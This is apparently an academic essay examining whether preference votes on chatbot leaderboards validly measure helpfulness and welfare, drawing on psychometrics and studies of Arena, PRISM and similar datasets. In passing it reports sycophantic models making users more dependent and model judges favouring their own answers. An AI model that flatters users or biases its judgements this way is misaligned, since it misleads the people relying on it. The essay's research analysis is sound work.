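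The charge of paternalism is harder to dismiss. Users are adults, and they know their goals and circumstances far better than an evaluator. The student may have a sick mother and one free hour. If evaluators mark down the answer she chose because it taught her nothing, they replace her priorities with their own, and a company that trains on their marks does the same to millions of people. OpenAI raises a related worry in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), writing that if its models obeyed instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality very broadly.

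Measuring welfare after the fact need not be paternalistic, because paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for her own good. A researcher who asks the tenant three months later whether she got her money back overrides no decision of hers. Asking can even show her more respect than relying on her vote, because she now knows what the letter achieved. John Stuart Mill, who opposed paternalism, allowed in *On Liberty* (1859) that one may seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since he does not want to fall into the river. Counting bankruptcy as a harm to the founder likewise relies on what the founder wants.

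Votes are also an odd way to respect individual choice, because once developers train on them, the tenant gets the kind of answer that thousands of strangers preferred, even if she would have picked a different one. The objection still holds when a developer pushes users towards something they have knowingly rejected, as the student may have rejected the lesson. But it is a weak defence of votes, because it gives a person's first impression more authority than her own later, better-informed view.

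### Does welfare cause its indicators or consist of them?

Psychometricians distinguish two ways a construct can relate to its *indicators*, the things a researcher records. In a *reflective* model, the construct causes the indicators. For example, anxiety makes people sweat, sleep badly and report that they are worried. In a *formative* model, the indicators make up the construct. For example, researchers often compute socioeconomic status from income, education and occupation. A woman who loses her job falls in status because the job was part of it.

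With η for the construct and xᵢ for each indicator, the two models are:

reflective: xᵢ = λᵢη + error

formative: η = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The loading λᵢ is how strongly the construct affects an indicator. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on determine how much each part counts towards the total.

The two models require different evidence. In a reflective model with standardized variables and uncorrelated errors, the correlation between two indicators equals the product of their loadings. If a single latent "usability" explained Hornbæk and Law's three correlations, it would therefore account for about 13% of the variance in satisfaction (0.196 × 0.164 / 0.247 = 0.13). A researcher can drop one weak indicator from a reflective model and still measure the same thing. In a formative model, income and education need not correlate at all, but an index that drops income measures something else. ISO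 describes usability as "composed of" its three parts, which fits a formative model better.

Welfare looks formative on most theories. Health, friendship and knowledge are parts of a good life on an objective list, and hedonists add up the pleasures and pains of a whole life. A man can be lonely and in excellent health, and no psychometrician should treat that as measurement error. If welfare is formative, a vote cannot stand for it in the way that one sum can stand for a pupil's arithmetic. Somebody has to choose the parts and weights, which is partly a moral decision. The causal account of validity that Borsboom and colleagues defend also fits badly, because an index does not cause the parts that compose it. (A general feeling of contentment could still fit the reflective model, if it causes people's answers to several questions about their lives.)

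### What correlations leave open

Researchers usually measure subjective well-being with questionnaires, and they validate these much as Cronbach and Meehl proposed. In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) accept the method in principle but object that researchers concentrate on the statistics and neglect the theory of what they are measuring.

The Satisfaction with Life Scale is a popular questionnaire with five items. One factor accounted for 66% of the variation in people's answers. The scores of 53 elderly people in Illinois also correlated 0.43 with ratings from an interview, which is adequate by the field's standards. But the interview concerned how active they had remained and how much they directed their own learning, and someone could do well on both and still be dissatisfied with life.

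Two measures can both pass such tests and still disagree, which is a deeper problem. In a global survey, people's evaluations of their lives correlated more strongly with material prosperity, while their reports of feelings correlated more strongly with things like having friends to count on and learning something new. Some researchers prefer life evaluations because they respond more to income and good governance. Alexandrova and Haybron reply that if hedonism is true, well-being may depend less on income and governance than those researchers assume. More correlations cannot settle this disagreement without some view of what well-being is.

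Their other example is the Positive and Negative Affect Scale, which was built by testing a long list of English mood words and using factor analysis to cut it to twenty. The final list includes "alert" and "attentive" but not joy, sadness or anxiety. If emotional well-being is formative, this procedure can remove essential parts of it because they add little statistically.

Alexandrova and Haybron propose that researchers also assess *normative validity*, or how far a measure respects whatever makes its construct important. They concede that philosophers disagree about this, and ask for at least a brief discussion in each validation article. They don't count how often researchers go wrong, but both of their examples are very widely used. *Is Well-being a Number?* adds that researchers check well-being questionnaires mostly against similar questionnaires or easily observed behaviour, which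 makes a philosophical question look technical and hides the value judgements. It is nonetheless optimistic that the science can be both value-laden and objective.

### A proposal to optimise for well-being

In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should offer at least one opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being instead of immediate approval. They would keep ordinary preference training for tasks such as coding and summarising. They are concerned about personal advice because, they argue, what people want to hear often differs from what serves them. They cite work in which sycophantic models made users more dependent.

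They define well-being as how far an interaction supports a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes, and decline to commit to one philosophical theory. Their outcomes include less regret, progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. These outcomes can conflict. A model that talks the founder out of his umbrella business may improve his beliefs but leave him regretting for years that he never tried. The definition does not settle which outcome should count for more.

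For measurement, they suggest following up with users days or weeks later and using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Alexandrova and Haybron's question about what the Satisfaction with Life Scale measures applies here too. Anyone who wants one training score from the PERMA Profiler must choose how to weight the parts of a good life it covers. One conversation about a deposit is also unlikely to change a user's answers to a questionnaire about their whole life.

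Anderson and colleagues would use these questionnaires alongside outcomes specific to the decision, which look more promising than the questionnaires. Recovering the deposit is good for the tenant on all three theories, because it relieves her, it is what she wanted, and it helps pay for her next home. The theories may disagree about the student's free evening, so an evaluator who scores it has to state which view of welfare the score assumes.

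To avoid paternalism, Anderson and colleagues would let users choose between a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them and a coach that challenges them. The model would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. They admit that defaults and labels would still steer people. This arrangement suits the student, who can pick the concierge at midnight and the coach on Saturday, but it helps the founder less because he prefers praise and may never choose the coach.

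## Reliability, scale and changing standards among raters

Votes must be repeatable to be evidence of help or welfare. If the tenant would have picked the other letter a day later, her vote is weak evidence of either. Premise 1 of the argument for preference scores requires that votes record people's judgements on a consistent scale, and premise 2 requires that those judgements carry over to other raters, requests and times. Researchers have tested parts of both premises on large sets of votes, and the results support some interpretations of a score much more than others.

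### How noise hides a relationship

Psychologists usually treat a measurement as a true score plus error, as Hedge, Powell and Sumner explain in *The reliability paradox* (2017). *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences. If real differences between models produce 60 units of variance and error produces 40, the reliability is 0.6. Hedge and colleagues stress that reliability falls when the people or things being compared are more alike, even if the error stays the same. A set of preference votes can therefore separate strong models from weak ones and still fail to rank the ten best correctly.

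Unreliable measures make correlations look weaker than they are. The formula, which *A standard for test reliability in group research* credits to the psychologist Charles Spearman, is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose tenants rate letters from a chatbot, and a researcher compares the ratings with whether the landlords paid. If both were measured without error, they would correlate at 0.8. But the ratings have a reliability of 0.6, and payment has a reliability of 0.5 as a sign of how much the letter helped, because some landlords pay anyway and others never do. The researcher will observe a correlation of 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.5), or 0.44. The ratings will seem to account for 19% of the variation in help, when the true figure is 64%.

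The researcher can also reverse the formula by dividing 0.44 by 0.55 to recover the 0.8. This works only if the two reliabilities are right and the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the researcher asks tenants how things turned out, instead of checking whether they got paid, a cheerful tenant may give high marks to both the letter and the outcome, which raises the correlation.

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, even a perfect relationship between the things they measure would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.55. So a weak correlation between votes and a noisy measure of success does not prove that people's preferences are a poor guide.

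### How far raters agree

People do not always make the same choice when they judge the same answers twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They did so for 73.9% of the pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better". There were only 29 slight preferences, so the true rate for those could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 75%. The participants were judging answers to their own questions, so misunderstanding what the user wanted can't explain why they changed their minds.

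Even expert raters often disagree. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged every pair. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs, counting cases where only one of them called a tie.

Sometimes the rater may have no preference to record. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a person who rated the same exchange three times on a 100-point scale. The user wrote "Hello", the chatbot offered to help, and the ratings were 10, 50 and 100. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*, because people give them only when someone asks. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues think this person did have views, but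 weighed balance against evasiveness differently each time.

They classified 25 of 44 such inconsistencies as non-attitudes. They had picked these cases because the ratings conflicted, so the proportion doesn't show how common non-attitudes are. In a wider set of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, each pair rated by the same person, the two ratings differed by 15 points or more in about 20% of cases. They accept that preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better.

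Model judges also have reliability problems. The three that Jha tested reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when the two answers swapped places.

### Why pooled votes can be reliable

A leaderboard can still be reliable when single votes are not, because random errors tend to cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of n pooled votes when a single vote has reliability r:

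pooled reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If one vote has a reliability of only 0.1, a hundred votes together have a reliability of 0.92, and a thousand have 0.99.

Preference scores can be very stable when averaged across conversations. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted the same advertisement at four places in the same answer and asked people which version they preferred. They then split the conversations at random into two halves and scored the four positions separately in each. The scores had a reliability of 0.975 for advertisements with a "sponsored" label and 0.966 for those without. However, ranking four positions is much easier than ranking hundreds of models.

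Pooling judgements reduces error less for reward models, because they learn from individual comparisons and developers often have only one or two judgements of each. Random errors still partly cancel across similar comparisons, but errors are not always random. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. Averaging all the ratings therefore made the requests look safer than the more consistent raters judged them to be.

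Pooling also doesn't correct errors that most raters share. If most tenants prefer a confident letter with the wrong deadline, ten thousand votes will measure that preference more precisely than a hundred, but the wrong letter will still win. A shared taste for long or neatly formatted answers would show up just as consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Her ratings may be perfectly consistent, but they measure the wrong thing if the developer wanted to know which answers were emotionally supportive. High reliability allows a score to track helpfulness closely, but it isn't evidence that the score does.

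### Does one scale fit every pair?

The Bradley–Terry model gives each language model a single score, so the results for A against B and B against C are enough to predict the result for A against C. If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If B also beats C 60% of the time, the model predicts that A will beat C with odds of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is a win rate of 69%. Researchers can test this prediction by collecting votes on A against C.

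The rule is closely related to an axiom proposed by the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959, that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. The economist Gerard Debreu soon found a problem with it. Two recordings of the same piece of music differ in only a few details, so listeners mostly agree on which is better. They disagree more when they compare either recording with a different kind of music. Listeners therefore choose the better recording over the other more often than its general popularity implies.

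Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for the same pattern in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. They sorted pairs of models by how closely they were related, before looking at any votes, and then added a multiplier k to the usual formula:

ln [ P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) ] = k(sᵢ − sⱼ)

They set k to 1 for unrelated models. If Bradley–Terry were right, it would also be 1 for relatives. After dropping ties, they found:

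| Pair | k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

In votes between two versions of a model, the log-odds of a win were 1.37 times what Bradley–Terry predicts. This turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while Bradley–Terry predicted 60.3% from their results against other models.

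One explanation is that voters' tastes cancel out when they compare related models. A voter who dislikes Llama's tone dislikes it in both answers, so her choice depends on the remaining differences. Suppose each voter's reaction to an answer is the model's true score plus noise, and that this noise has correlation ρ between two related models' answers and is uncorrelated between unrelated models' answers. Then the multiplier is k = 1/√(1 − ρ), and a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. The data fit this explanation, but Bakshi and colleagues cannot rule out others.

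The size of the effect depends on how one treats ties, which are more common between related models. Counting a tie as half a win for each side, as Arena does, lowered the multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, with wide margins of error.

Correcting for all this barely changed the leaderboard's order, because about 89% of votes compared unrelated models. The corrected ranking had a correlation of 0.9999 with the original, and no model's score changed by more than 8 points.

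The correction matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. Scores based on votes comparing each version with other models understate the difference between the two. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, win rates estimated in this indirect way stayed 2.5 points off no matter how many votes were used. About 260 direct votes between the two versions brought the typical error down to 3 points, and more votes would reduce it further.

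Debreu's example also shows why a gap in scores doesn't measure how much more one model helps. Suppose a new version of a chatbot writes the tenant the same letter as the old one, but with a typing error corrected. Nearly every voter would choose the corrected letter, so the new version would win by a huge margin, although hardly any tenant would be better off. A win rate measures how consistently people prefer one answer, so it can be high even when they prefer it only slightly.

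### Voters who become harder to please

Psychometricians say a test has *measurement invariance* when its scores mean the same thing across groups and over time. *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age*, a study of a children's intelligence test, explains that a test should show a difference between people only if they differ in the attribute it measures. Likewise, a group's scores should change over time only if the attribute changes. *Questions to Measure Enjoyment of and Satisfaction With Physical Activity* points out that if people's understanding of a question shifts, their answers can change while the attribute stays the same.

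Language models allow an unusually clean test of invariance over time, because a model can stay exactly the same for years. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1,260,967 Arena votes between fixed model versions from May 2023 to August 2024. Within the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least fifty votes in both an early and a late period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

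Voters' choices between the two answers hardly changed. In 2024, when Arena collected most of these votes, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). The evidence for 2023 is less clear, because the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points in the early months, when there were few votes and models.

A simple model explains how both results can hold. Suppose a voter presses "both are bad" when neither answer meets her minimum standard. She sees two letters that she would score at 60 and 50. If her standard is 55, she votes for the first. If her standard later rises to 65, her absolute judgement changes and she rejects both, but her comparative judgement still favours the first.

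The rise was still 1.57 points a month after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the requests, and 1.30 on easy requests in English. Harder questions therefore do not seem to explain all of it, although the adjustments are imperfect because the data did not include the requests themselves. New people joining does not explain all of it either, since the rise was 1.90 points a month among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month. Newcomers also arrived with higher standards. Each later month of arrival added 1.25 points to the chance that a person's first vote would be "both are bad".

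The most likely explanation is that people had got used to better models. It is unclear from the data whether they wanted more from an answer or had become better at spotting its faults, and the researchers identified voters only by a code derived from their network address. Still, the same voter became harsher about the same pair of models, which is hard to explain unless the voter changed.

Star ratings, thumbs and "both are bad" votes are absolute judgements, so a rating given in 2023 may not mean the same as an identical rating given a year later. A company whose chatbot gets fewer thumbs up each month may conclude that an update made it worse, when its customers have only come to expect more. Absolute ratings can also hide improvement. The average Arena model of August 2024 would have been expected to score 78% against the average model of May 2023. Anyone who looked only at the share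 of "both are bad" votes would have missed most of that progress, because it was 19.4% at the start of the period and 20.6% at the end.

Chen and colleagues show that frozen reference models can correct much of the drift. For each of eighteen frozen models, they used pairs without that model to estimate how much harsher voters had become, then subtracted this estimate from the model's own results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes for a company's chatbot rises from 20% in January to 26% in June, while the share for pairs of unchanged models rises from 17% to 23% with the same voters. All six points of the chatbot's rise would then come from the voters.

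The company should remove the drift if it wants to know whether the chatbot has changed. But if tenants now depend on chatbots for serious legal problems, they may be right to demand more of them, and an adjusted score would hide their dissatisfaction. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted scores.

Comparative votes avoid the problem of drifting standards, but only because they contain no standard at all.

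### Different people, different rankings

Petrova and colleagues designed their panel study, HUMAINE, partly to find out whether a ranking from one group of people holds for another. They recruited similar numbers of people from 22 groups, defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and let participants choose their own topics. They then fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model that gave each of 28 language models a general score plus an adjustment for every age, ethnic and political group, and weighted the results to match the American and British censuses.

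Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. But a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

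Some of this movement must be noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But noise would also have moved the rankings by ethnicity and politics, so the larger shifts by age probably reflect a real difference between younger and older people.

It is harder to tell why older and younger people's votes differ. Older people may get more help from different answers, perhaps because they ask about different things. In that case the scores could be invariant, and a charity for older tenants would only need its own ranking. Or the two groups may mean different things by "better", such as accuracy for one and friendliness for the other. The votes would then measure different attributes in each group, and their average would have no clear meaning. HUMAINE cannot separate these explanations because it recorded people's preferences but not how much the answers helped them.

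The choice between experts and crowdworkers also matters. Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts and crowdworkers picked opposite winners in 9.2% of them. These were probably the easier cases, so the overall rate may be higher.

Yet the six models came out in the same order whichever group Jha used. This is weak evidence that rankings are stable, because the models were fairly far apart. Switching groups typically moved a model's win rate by about 1.9 points. Jha calculates that with ten models evenly spaced over the same range, a shift of that size would change at least one model's rank 86% of the time, and with twenty models it almost certainly would. The calculation extrapolates from only six models, but public leaderboards list far more than twenty.

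Using a model as the judge does not remove the need to choose whose ratings to rely on. All three model judges in Jha's study agreed with the crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts.

### Which readings hold up

A large leaderboard is a good guide to which models its own voters preferred when they voted, at least where the margins of error don't overlap. Premise 1 holds well enough for that, but not well enough to justify treating the points as units of helpfulness or using the scores to calculate exactly how often a new version would beat its predecessor. Developers also can't compare approval rates from different years without unchanged models as a reference. A single vote is even weaker evidence, especially when the voter had only a slight preference.

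Premise 2 needs checking for each new use. In HUMAINE, Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead was fairly stable across age groups but Magistral Medium's position was not, and nobody could have known this from the overall ranking. The housing charity could check the premise by asking some of its callers to compare two chatbots on their own questions. If callers really prefer one chatbot 60% of the time, about 200 votes, not counting ties, would give the charity an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

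## What preference votes reward besides help

Premise 3 requires that voters prefer an answer because it would help more. The charity's callers might all agree on which of two chatbots is better, and agree again a year later, but be responding to something other than help. The premise can fail through either of Messick's two kinds of fault. Votes can miss part of helpfulness (construct underrepresentation), or something that helps nobody can change which answer wins (construct-irrelevant variance).

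### What the votes leave out

Chiang and colleagues found that the conversations behind about 240,000 early Arena votes averaged only 1.3 turns. These votes therefore contain little evidence about how well a model would help a tenant who comes back with her landlord's reply.

Compar:IA, a French government website that works much like Arena, has the same gap. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 of its votes and found that only 11.3% followed more than one user message. The data don't identify voters either, so nobody can check whether the voters resemble the people who use a particular chatbot.

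In May 2026, Arena began to count ordinary chats, which include earlier turns and contain longer and harder requests. But difficult professional questions are still rare. When Arena introduced a ranking for expert-level requests in November 2025, only 5.5% of all requests qualified. It also began to publish rankings for eight occupational fields, including law and government, which would suit a housing charity better than the general ranking.

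Votes also don't penalize errors that voters fail to notice. In July 2026, Arena began to check facts as well as count votes. It sampled roughly 130,000 text comparisons, broke the answers into separate claims, and had AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim was true. The answer with the higher average probability won on factuality, and Arena then used a Bradley–Terry model to turn these wins into scores. Across models, factuality scores correlated positively but only weakly with preference scores, and Arena describes the two as "largely orthogonal". Among occupational fields, legal and government answers were the least accurate.

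Voters' carelessness may not explain all of this. A model that makes one safe claim and stops is completely factual but not very useful, so voters are right to mark it down. But the result means a charity can't assume that the most popular chatbot is also the least likely to invent a deadline.

### Length, layout and confidence

Researchers noticed early on that people reward features they weren't asked to judge. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models rate deliberately flawed answers, and found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. In 2024, Hosking and colleagues found that people overestimate how factual assertive answers are. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) describe other work from that time, which found that reward models and model judges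 favour longer answers.

Chen and colleagues, who also wrote the study of Arena's increasingly harsh voters, then compared such features with the qualities people say they want. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its participants first rated how much it mattered to them that an AI's answers be factual, safe, creative and so on. Each participant then held about six conversations. In each conversation, up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models, scored by 1,396 participants.

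The researchers computed twelve features from the text of each answer. Seven were *text proxies*, rough stand-ins for qualities in the survey. For "factual and informative", for example, they counted numbers and capitalised words, and for "helpful and relevant" they measured how close the answer's meaning was to the request. The survey had not asked about the other five features, which included length. They compared answers to the same request, adjusting for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. These are some of the results:

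| Feature | In the survey? | Difference in score per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the request | Yes | +3.69 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.58 |
| Warnings and caveats | Yes | +0.05 |

The model and screen position explained 19.5% of the variation in scores within conversations. Adding the seven proxies raised this to 22.6%, while adding the five other features instead raised it to 23.1%. So the features the survey left out predicted scores at least as well as the proxies for what it covered.

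The length effect is not necessarily a bias, since a longer answer may include something a shorter one lacks. This is especially plausible in PRISM, where the median answer was only 57 words long because the study capped length. The French votes fit this explanation. Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among answers shorter than the median, compared with 6.3% among longer answers.

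Many PRISM participants also knew what length they wanted. In written feedback, at least 24% asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. Those who tended to ask for shorter answers gave length less weight when they scored their other conversations. But participants also thought longer answers were more factual, which extra length does not guarantee.

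### Do people reward what they say they value?

Participants' votes mostly don't reflect their stated priorities, as measured by the text proxies. On average, participants who ranked factuality or creativity highly gave no clearly greater weight to the matching proxy.

Chen and colleagues got a different result when they measured these qualities by other participants' ratings of how factual, creative or safe each model's chosen answers were. Participants who cared more about a quality gave higher scores to models that other people rated as strong on it. In an analysis with both measures, each standard deviation of stated importance added 0.85 points (standard error 0.23) to the weight on other participants' ratings and 0.00 to the weight on the text proxy. The effect disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched people's priorities with the wrong qualities, so it was not just due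 to everyone liking good models.

Most of the proxies were poor, which probably explains much of the difference. The proxy for helpfulness, for instance, was almost unrelated to how helpful participants found the answers. Someone who looked only at the proxies could mistake a flaw in the word counts for evidence that people don't know what they want.

This partly supports premise 3, because people's scores do follow the qualities they care about, as other people perceive them. But people can perceive a response as factual when it isn't. If a confident tone makes a letter seem accurate to everyone, a tenant who values accuracy will reward the tone, and her votes will still match her stated priorities.

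### How style control works

The style terms in Arena's Bradley–Terry formula follow a method that LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced. With one feature, such as length, the formula becomes:

ln [ P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) ] = sᵢ − sⱼ + γd

Here d is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length, and γ is the weight that voters give it, which Arena estimates from all the votes at once. Because of the division, an answer of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) counts as much longer than one of 20, but an answer of 520 tokens counts as barely longer than one of 500.

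Suppose model A always writes longer answers than model B and beats it 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the votes as a whole imply that this much extra length multiplies the odds of winning by 1.2, style control divides 1.5 by 1.2. That leaves A with odds of 1.25 to 1, a win rate of 56%, and cuts its rating lead from 70 points to 39. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) states the question behind the method as "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?"

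Length control, which Dubois and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes the same kind of correction to the verdicts of model judges.

In the first version, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had the largest effect, and *WorldPM* (2025) also found that length had a larger effect than formatting in models trained to predict preferences.

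On Compar:IA, it is harder to say which feature matters. Zilinskas and colleagues estimated how much one standard deviation more of each feature raised the odds of winning, first on its own and then alongside others:

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |

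The estimates shrink because long answers also tend to have headings, lists and bold type, so an estimate for one feature alone includes some of the effect of the others. The remaining 11% increase in the odds of winning for bold type would raise an even chance to 52.6%. A varied vocabulary was associated with a larger increase, 16.8%.

Small effects on single votes can still change a model's rank by many places when many models have similar scores. Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places.

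The adjusted rankings did not agree better than the raw one with tests that have right answers, although one would expect them to if the adjustment removed only bias. Across 38 models, the raw ranking correlated 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of performance on such tests. The correlation was 0.70 after the adjustment for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The declines could be chance, but they don't suggest that the adjusted ranking is more accurate.

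### When style is part of help

One reason may be that better models also organise their answers better. Style control would then discount some of what makes them good. Arena acknowledges this problem for length, and its *Sentiment Control*, which applies the same method to positive tone, includes a similar caveat. The traits are also hard to separate in practice. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) found that asking a model for concise answers makes it seem less expert.

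Layout can help readers. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar cues improved people's memory of teaching material and their ability to apply it. In the French data, bold type was especially strongly associated with winning on legal questions (+43.9%), although the estimates for single subjects are rough. Voters may find legal answers hard to navigate, or they may be unable to check the law and so judge by appearance.

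The association between bold type and winning was also weaker in longer conversations, falling from 15.8% after a single message to 3.1% after several. Voters may rely less on layout once they have seen how a model handles corrections. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, so other differences between short and long conversations could explain the drop.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend an experiment that varies the formatting and keeps the content fixed. This would show whether formatting changes votes, but testing whether it helps would require a second measurement. Tenants could read the same advice with or without headings, vote, and then try to state what they must do and by when. If headings win votes but don't improve tenants' answers, the headings are irrelevant to this kind of help. If headings do improve the answers, a ranking that removes their effect is less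 useful to the charity.

Until someone runs such experiments, it is sensible to publish both rankings, as Zilinskas and colleagues suggest. Arena has found that one correction doesn't suit every use. In August 2025 it went back to the ordinary formula for its search ranking because style affected search votes differently.

### What model judges reward

Replacing voters with a model adds preferences that people don't share. In September 2026, Arena reported that model judges choose their own answers 70% more often than humans choose those answers.

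Model judges also overrate personalised answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared answers that drew on stored facts about them with answers that didn't. When the answering model had ordinary instructions to use these facts where relevant, participants preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of cases and the plain one in 41.9%. Model judges chose the personalised answers much more often than the participants did. A judge that saw the same facts correctly predicted people's clear preferences only 59.6% of the time.

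*Style Outweighs Substance* reports that model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures, such as safety and world knowledge. Developers who use a model judge therefore need evidence that premise 3 holds for that judge, and can't rely on studies of human voters to show it.

### Testing for a general impression

Raters often form one overall impression and let it influence every specific judgement, which psychologists call a halo effect. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to detect such problems, the *multitrait–multimethod matrix*. A researcher measures at least two attributes by at least two methods and correlates all the resulting measures with one another. The measures have *convergent validity* if different methods give similar results for the same attribute, and *discriminant validity* if measures of different attributes don't correlate too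 strongly.

In this invented example, users rate many answers for helpfulness and accuracy. A researcher also measures helpfulness by whether users complete their tasks, and accuracy by a professional fact-check. Reliabilities are in brackets.

| | Helpfulness, user rating | Accuracy, user rating | Helpfulness, task results | Accuracy, fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, user rating | (0.85) | | | |
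| Accuracy, user rating | 0.75 | (0.85) | | |
| Helpfulness, task results | 0.30 | 0.27 | (0.80) | |
| Accuracy, fact-check | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.40 | (0.80) |

The most important correlations are 0.30 for helpfulness and 0.28 for accuracy, because each compares two methods of measuring the same attribute. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) sets out Campbell and Fiske's criteria, which require these correlations to be higher than those between different attributes, whether measured by different methods or the same one. They are only slightly higher than the correlations between different attributes measured by different methods (0.27 and 0.26). They are far lower than the same-method correlation of 0.75 between users' ratings of helpfulness and accuracy.

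Perhaps helpful answers really are accurate ones. But then task results and fact-checks should agree about as closely as the two user ratings do, and they correlate at only 0.40. Unreliable measurement can't account for the gap. Correcting for it with Spearman's formula gives 0.50 for the outside measures and 0.88 for the user ratings. The extra agreement must come from something the user ratings share, and the obvious candidate is that the same person gave both after forming one impression of the answer. (The low 0.30 has other possible causes too. Task results may miss a kind of help that users noticed, such as reassurance.)

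PRISM shows part of this pattern. Across its 21 models, average ratings on the seven qualities had a mean pairwise correlation of 0.92. A halo effect would produce this, but so would some models being better than others on all seven qualities. Participants made some finer distinctions, since their priorities still predicted their scores after Chen and colleagues removed the effect of the models' overall perceived quality. PRISM has no task results or fact-checks to fill in the rest of the matrix.

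*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) shows that the full test is feasible by applying it to personality traits of programs that imitate users. In 99% of 360 tests, measurements of the same trait by two methods agreed better than chance. Only 71% passed the harder comparison with different traits measured by the same method, which the invented user ratings fail.

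### Agreement with experts and with other tests

The best-known evidence of convergence for Arena comes from Chiang and colleagues, who asked two experts to judge some of the answer pairs that the site's voters had judged. For pairs from GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, voters agreed with the two experts 73% and 78% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 90% of the time. For pairs from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, voters agreed with the experts 74% and 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time, so one expert agreed with the voters more often than with the other expert. Chiang and colleagues attributed the voters' disagreements with the experts mostly to mistakes and overlooked factual errors by voters.

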